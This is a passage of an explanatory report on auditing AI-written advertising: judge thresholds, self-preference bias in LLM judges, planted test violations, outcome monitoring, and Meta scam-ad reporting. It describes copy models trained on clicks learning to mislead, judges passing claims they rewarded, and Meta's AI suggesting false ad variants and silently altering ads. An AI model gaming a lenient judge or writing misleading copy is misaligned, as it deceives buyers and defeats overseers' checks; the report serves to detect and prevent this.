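A team can usually make a judge stricter, which helps it catch more misleading texts but also makes it flag more good ones. The rates below are invented, and a person takes five minutes to review each flag.

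| Catches | Wrongly flags | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Hours of review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.5% | 138 | 92 | 49 | 74% | 16 |
| 80% | 2% | 184 | 46 | 195 | 49% | 32 |
| 95% | 10% | 219 | 11 | 977 | 18% | 100 |

The strictest setting finds 35 more misleading texts than the middle one and takes 68 more hours of review, or about two hours for each additional misleading text. Spending that long is reasonable to stop a false claim about a medicine, but probably not one about a paperback. At the middle setting, a platform with a million new texts a day would need nearly 400 full-time reviewers on duty.

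A simple rule for setting the threshold is to send a text to a person when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the text misleads, L is the harm if it runs, and c is the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs $3. If a misleading supplement ad does $300 of harm, a person should see any supplement text with more than a 1% chance of misleading. For a bookstore ad that would do $15 of harm, the threshold is 20%. A judge's stated confidence can't serve as p until the team has checked it against texts that people have reviewed. About one in ten of the texts that it scores at 10% should turn out to mislead.

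High-risk products also tend to have more misleading copy, so a text that passes the check is more likely to be misleading. In Baidu's tests, 14% of health texts failed the faithfulness check. If 140 of 1,000 health texts are misleading, the judge from the first example catches 112 of them and raises 17 false alarms, so 87% of its flags are right. But 28 of the 871 texts it passes are misleading, or 3.2%, compared with 0.5% in the general stream. For these products, people should read the texts that pass as well as the ones the judge flags.

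### Why the reviewer should be a different model

The judge model that supplied the reward in training shouldn't review the ads, because it would pass the same false claims it rewarded. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against a small judge earned higher and higher scores from it, while their scores from a separate, stronger judge eventually fell.

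The reviewer should also come from a different model family than the writing model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judge models on criteria that a program could verify, such as "no commas". Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met when they had written the output. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. On medical answers, the bias was worse for criteria that describe a fault, and "contains a misleading claim" is that kind of criterion.

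The size of this bias varies. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that judges were only modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign of the bias in one set of answers. The bias is easy to avoid, though. *CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge that comes from the same vendor as the model it is scoring, and an ad reviewer can follow the same rule.

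A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each miss 20% of misleading texts independently, and either can flag a text, together they miss 4%, or about 9 of the 230. If they miss the same texts, the second judge only adds false alarms. Judges from different vendors can still miss the same texts if they follow the same written rules, as Baidu's did.

### Planting known violations

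Purpura and colleagues' method of creating data also suits tests with planted violations. A language model rewrote a compliant email to break one requirement, changing as little else as possible. In separate steps, it explained the violation and confirmed that it was there. It then repaired the email, producing a compliant version in nearly the same style. With such pairs, a judge can't score well just by recognising the style of bad copy.

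For advertising, the team should plant each kind of error separately:

- a changed number or a dropped qualifier
- evidence from a similar product
- an invented customer
- a missing charge
- a benefit that the ad only implies
- a deadline that has passed

People should check the planted violations, since a model may fail to insert one or accidentally add a second. About 250 planted violations are enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 good texts, which should come from the ordinary stream of copy.

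Planted errors can also be useful for training. Ahmed and colleagues trained one version of their system on invented misleading ads instead of real ones. It caught about as many misleading ads as the full version, but wrongly flagged 22% of good ads, compared with 19% for the full version. A team that trains on planted errors should add every new kind of violation that its reviewers find.

The team should repeat the test whenever the writing model, judge or prompt changes. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) tested a program that detects ads hidden in chatbot answers. The program caught 94% of the ads in a reference set but only 71% of those that newer models wrote in a covert, emotional style. The style may explain part of the drop, but an advertiser's writing model can also start producing copy in a different style.

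### What people add and what they miss

Human reviewers can ask an advertiser for missing evidence, recognise a trick that no rule mentions, and judge whether a funeral director's ad exploits grief. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends reserving their attention for such hard cases and having the model supply reasons to help them.

But a single reviewer isn't a reliable standard. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, three reviewers deciding by majority vote caught 3.3 percentage points more of the violations than one reviewer did, and wrongly flagged 1.9 points fewer of the harmless items. Some models did better than the single reviewer on one measure but usually worse on the other. For high-risk copy, a second person should review the text independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

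Copy that people write or edit needs the same check. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared property descriptions with the listings they were based on and found more unsupported statements in estate agents' descriptions than in those from its AI system. Some of the agents' additions may have been true, because an agent may know things about a house that aren't in the listing.

Human reviewers struggle most when there are many variants to check. Someone reading the fortieth version of the Noctary ad may not notice that it has lost the words "then $6". If each version has a 2.3% chance of being misleading, independently of the others, a batch of 50 has a 69% chance of containing at least one misleading version. If a judge catches 80% of misleading versions, the chance that at least one gets through is still 21%. That version may also get far more than a fiftieth of the impressions, because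 the delivery system shows ads more often when people click on them.

Advertisers can also keep rewording a false claim until it passes. If a judge misses a false claim 20% of the time, and its mistakes on different wordings are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten rewordings will get through. The review system should therefore store rejected claims as well as rejected texts. When a person decides that nothing in the record supports "helps you sleep better", that decision should apply to every rewording until the advertiser supplies new evidence.

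Reviewing claims this way also saves work, since 50 versions of an ad may contain only six or seven different claims. A person can rule on each claim once, and software can apply the rulings to the whole batch. The judge still has to read every version in full, because two approved lines can mislead when they appear together. For example, "Tested in a sleep laboratory" and "See how you slept" might mislead if a picture between them shows a doctor handing out pills.

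## Watching what happens after publication

Some misleading ads will pass every check before they run. Buyers can then supply evidence that a judge model doesn't have, because they know what they expected and what arrived.

### Signs that buyers were misled

People return headphones that broke in the post as well as headphones that an ad oversold, so a return rate alone is weak evidence that the copy misled buyers. A team has to compare buyers who saw different copy. The next table uses invented rates and assumes that copy from a model trained on clicks raises each warning sign by 40%. The last column uses the formula from the before-and-after test.

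| Warning sign | Other causes | Plain copy | Optimised copy | Needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return | Damage, wrong size | 5% | 7% | 2,200 buyers |
| Complaint | Slow delivery | 1% | 1.4% | 11,600 buyers |
| Chargeback | Stolen card | 0.2% | 0.28% | 59,000 buyers |
| Subscription cancelled in the first paid month | Lost interest | 20% | 28% | 440 subscribers |
| Buyer expected something the product doesn't do | Reviews, earlier beliefs | 15% | 21% | 640 survey answers |

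A chargeback happens when a buyer asks their bank to reverse a card payment. Teams should count the chargebacks that buyers open rather than the ones sellers lose, because sellers can lose fewer even when buyers are just as unhappy. At the retailer studied by Fang and colleagues, an AI agent that contested chargebacks raised the retailer's success rate by 15%.

The timing of cancellations also helps. If many Noctary users cancel within hours of their first $6 charge, they probably didn't know it was coming.

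For the last row, the team surveys buyers before the product arrives, since people may remember their expectations differently after using it. The team asks what buyers expect the app to do and how much they expect it to cost, starting with an open question as in a copy test, and compares the answers with the product record. If one buyer in ten replies, the team needs to survey about 6,400 buyers in each group to get 640 answers per group.

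### Comparing optimised and unoptimised copy

The unoptimised copy should come from the same writing model before its response training, given the same product records and prompts. Both sets of copy should pass the same review before they run.

The team then randomly assigns people to one kind of copy and keeps them in that group throughout, as Fang and colleagues did in six of their seven experiments. If someone saw both versions before buying, the team couldn't tell which one had misled them. The platform also has to deliver both versions to similar audiences, which ordinary ad tests often fail to do.

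The main result should be the number of bad outcomes per person assigned. The return rate among buyers is useful too, but the copy affects who buys, and livelier copy may attract people who often return things anyway. As in the before-and-after test, the team should set a stopping threshold in advance.

Most of Fang and colleagues' experiments lasted between a week and two months, which is too short to follow a subscription. After release, a provider can keep 5% of people on the unoptimised copy indefinitely. With that split, detecting a rise in the return rate from 5% to 7% would take about 1,000 buyers in the small group and 19,000 in the large one. At the headphone example's rate of 124 purchases per 100,000 impressions, the small group would reach 1,000 buyers after about 800,000 impressions.

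### Products that leave no trace

For some products, such as the joint supplement, returns and complaints would show nothing even if the copy misled every buyer. Someone who buys insurance may learn what the policy excludes only when they make a claim, years later. A $4 phone case isn't worth the postage to return, and sellers often don't refund downloads or concert tickets. A man who bought a useless baldness cure may be too embarrassed to complain. If the seller disappears, only the banks may have a record of what happened.

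The expectation survey still works for most of these products because it doesn't depend on buyers discovering the truth. Suppose 30% of people who saw the optimised supplement ad believe a clinical trial supports the product, compared with 10% in the other group. If the record contains no trial, the copy is misleading people, even if they are happy.

### Feeding the outcomes back into training

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, worked on training with refunds, using data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. Their model predicts which clicks lead to purchases that people keep. It doesn't write copy, but a copywriting model trained on returns would face the same delays. For each click, it estimates

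P(purchase kept) = P(purchase) × (1 − P(refund | purchase))

Purchases and refunds can happen after the training data is collected, so the data counts some clicks that will lead to a purchase as failures and some purchases that will be refunded as successes. Luo and colleagues add the late purchases and refunds to the data when they happen, and weight examples by how often such events arrive late.

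They scored models by how often they ranked a kept purchase above another click, where guessing would score 0.5. A model that never updated scored 0.735, their method scored 0.759, and a model with complete outcomes scored 0.764. Their method therefore recovered most of the performance lost to the delay.

However, most refunds in the data came quickly, and the method did best when it waited no more than about 14 minutes for a refund before provisionally treating a purchase as kept. A buyer who cancels that fast hasn't tried the product, so these refunds are probably better evidence of hasty purchases than of misleading descriptions.

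Comparing ad copy before most returns have arrived can reverse the result. In the headphone example, buyers eventually return 5% of 124 purchases from the honest text and 20% of 132 from the overstated one. Until about 40% of the returns have arrived, the overstated text appears to produce more kept purchases. If 30% of returns usually arrive in the first week, the team can divide that week's returns by 0.3 to estimate the total. This estimate will be too low if misled buyers take longer than others to return their purchases.

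Complaints are too rare to score individual ads. An ad with 124 purchases has a 29% chance of receiving no complaints if the complaint rate is 1%, and a 17% chance if the rate is 1.4%. Developers can pool complaints about the same kind of claim across many ads, but they should probably use them to correct the judge model rather than add them to the reward. If several buyers thought Noctary was free, the developer can add that reading to the specification. Developers should keep the expectation survey out of training altogether so that it remains an independent check.

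### Automated monitoring by the British regulator

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) looks for misleading ads without waiting for complaints. ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* describes software that collects paid ads from social media, search engines and websites, along with influencers' posts. AI models select the ads relevant to a topic and flag possible breaches, and human experts decide what to do about them.

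The ASA's AI monitoring system scanned 28 million ads in 2024, according to the ASA, and 59.6 million in 2025, according to its *2025 objectives and KPIs*. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* reports that the system led to 68 formal rulings in 2025, or 23% of those the regulator published. The article also credits the system with getting 22,383 ads changed or removed, but ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* attributes that number to all the regulator's work, including resolving more than 40,000 complaints.

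In one project, the ASA collected nearly 6,000 alcohol ads from early 2025, and 96% appeared to follow the rules. But 48% of the ads it assessed for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, and many didn't state the alcohol content clearly. Another project covered 50,000 pieces of content from 509 influencer accounts. Of the influencer ads that experts reviewed, 57% followed the disclosure rules, up from 35% in 2021, and 34% had no disclosure.

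These projects mostly found faults visible in the ad, such as a missing label. To check Noctary's claim about its laboratory test, the regulator would have to ask the company for the results. The 96% for alcohol ads therefore doesn't mean that 96% of them were true, and most of the 60 million ads got far less than a full check of their claims.

### What researchers can see in advertisement libraries

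Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public, searchable library of their ads. Each ad must stay in the library for a year after it last runs. The library must show each ad's content, the advertiser, who paid, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. If the platform removes an ad as illegal or against its own rules, the library must replace the content and the names of the advertiser and payer with the reason for the removal. Researchers who haven't saved a copy therefore lose the text of some of the worst ads.

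Article 39 doesn't require platforms to show whether a model wrote the text, what it was trained to maximise, or how many people clicked or bought. A researcher who finds "an unbeatable price" in an ad library can't tell whether the seller typed it or Meta's tool added it. Google now labels AI-made ads, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, but a label doesn't show what a model learned to do. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study certain risks to society, and they may have a better chance of getting prompts and rejected drafts that way.

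A platform can also make its ad library look cleaner than the ads it runs. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a December 2025 article, based on internal Meta documents, which reports that Meta learned Japanese regulators were searching its Ad Library for scams. According to the article, staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

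Meta replied that this isn't misleading, because it also removes the ads from its platforms. Removing them is a benefit, but it makes the search useless for measuring how many scam ads remain. If 100 of 1,000 scam ads contain the popular search terms and Meta deletes those 100, a regulator who searches for the terms finds none, although 900 are still running. To estimate how common scams are, researchers need random samples or search terms that the platform can't predict.

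### What Meta earns from scam ads

A platform is in the best position to find misleading ads, but it loses revenue when it removes them. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta expected regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion.

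Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It let likely scammers below that threshold, such as an advertiser with a 90% chance of being a fraud, keep advertising at a higher price. The team that vets advertisers was instructed in a February 2025 document not to take action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give an updated figure. He said that the 0.15% wasn't a hard limit, and that in tests the higher prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. There may have been fewer scams, but people may also have given up reporting them. According to a 2023 document, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected an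 estimated 96% of valid user reports about scam messages.

The $16 billion includes illegal gambling and leaves out ordinary sellers who exaggerate, so it doesn't measure misleading copy. A test by the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz is more relevant. He created ads asking whether people wanted a weekly return of 10%, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's AI suggested ten variants, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", and prompted him to approve them all. He declined because some of the claims were false. His own version ran anyway and reached more than 20,000 people.

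Several authorities have since taken action:

- In May 2026 the County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleged that Meta's AI tools help scammers create ads. The complaint relies heavily on the Reuters articles, including Horwitz's test, so it adds little independent evidence.
- On October 22, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* alleges that Meta helped "create, refine, and distribute" them. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*.
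- On December 3, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads. It based this on its own investigation, which found that millions of deceptive ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

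None of these cases has produced a final decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The maximum fine would exceed a year's revenue from the ads with clear signs of fraud, but the $1 billion in penalties that Meta expected would not.

### Records an auditor would need

When a buyer complains about an ad, an auditor has to find out where the mistake began. If the model that wrote the ad was trained on audience response, the auditor needs more than the finished ad and the evidence for its claims.

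| Record | What the auditor can find out |
| --- | --- |
| Product record as it stood when the ad ran | Whether the evidence supported the claim on that day |
| Full prompt, including any description of the audience | Whether the advertiser requested the claim or the model added it |
| Model version | Which other ads may have the same fault |
| Reward definition, with its weights and judge model | Whether a misleading text could earn more than an honest one |
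| Rejected variants, with reasons | Whether the people or software choosing between drafts favour exaggeration |
| Review decisions | Who approved the ad, what evidence they saw and whether they overruled a flag |
| Every text that ran, with dates, impressions and later complaints | How many people saw the claim and what happened afterwards |

Companies often delete rejected drafts, but these can show whether a problem comes from the writing model or from how drafts are selected. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts exaggerate. If 30% of the published ads exaggerate, whoever or whatever selects the drafts is making the problem worse. If the published share is also 10%, selection isn't adding to the problem, and the developer should look at the writing model first. The log of drafts should also record why each published one was chosen.

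The record of which ads ran has to come from the delivery system, because the advertiser's files may be wrong. In Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), the head of the clothing brand Snag Tights says that Meta's AI tools changed the brand's ads without the brand's knowledge. An auditor who read only the approved versions would have missed those changes.

The auditor should also pick the ads to examine at random from the delivery log, since a company could otherwise offer its cleanest examples. To make later changes detectable, the company can give an outside body a dated digital fingerprint of each record, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone altered the file, the code would no longer match. The outside body wouldn't need to see the prompts or product files until an audit began.
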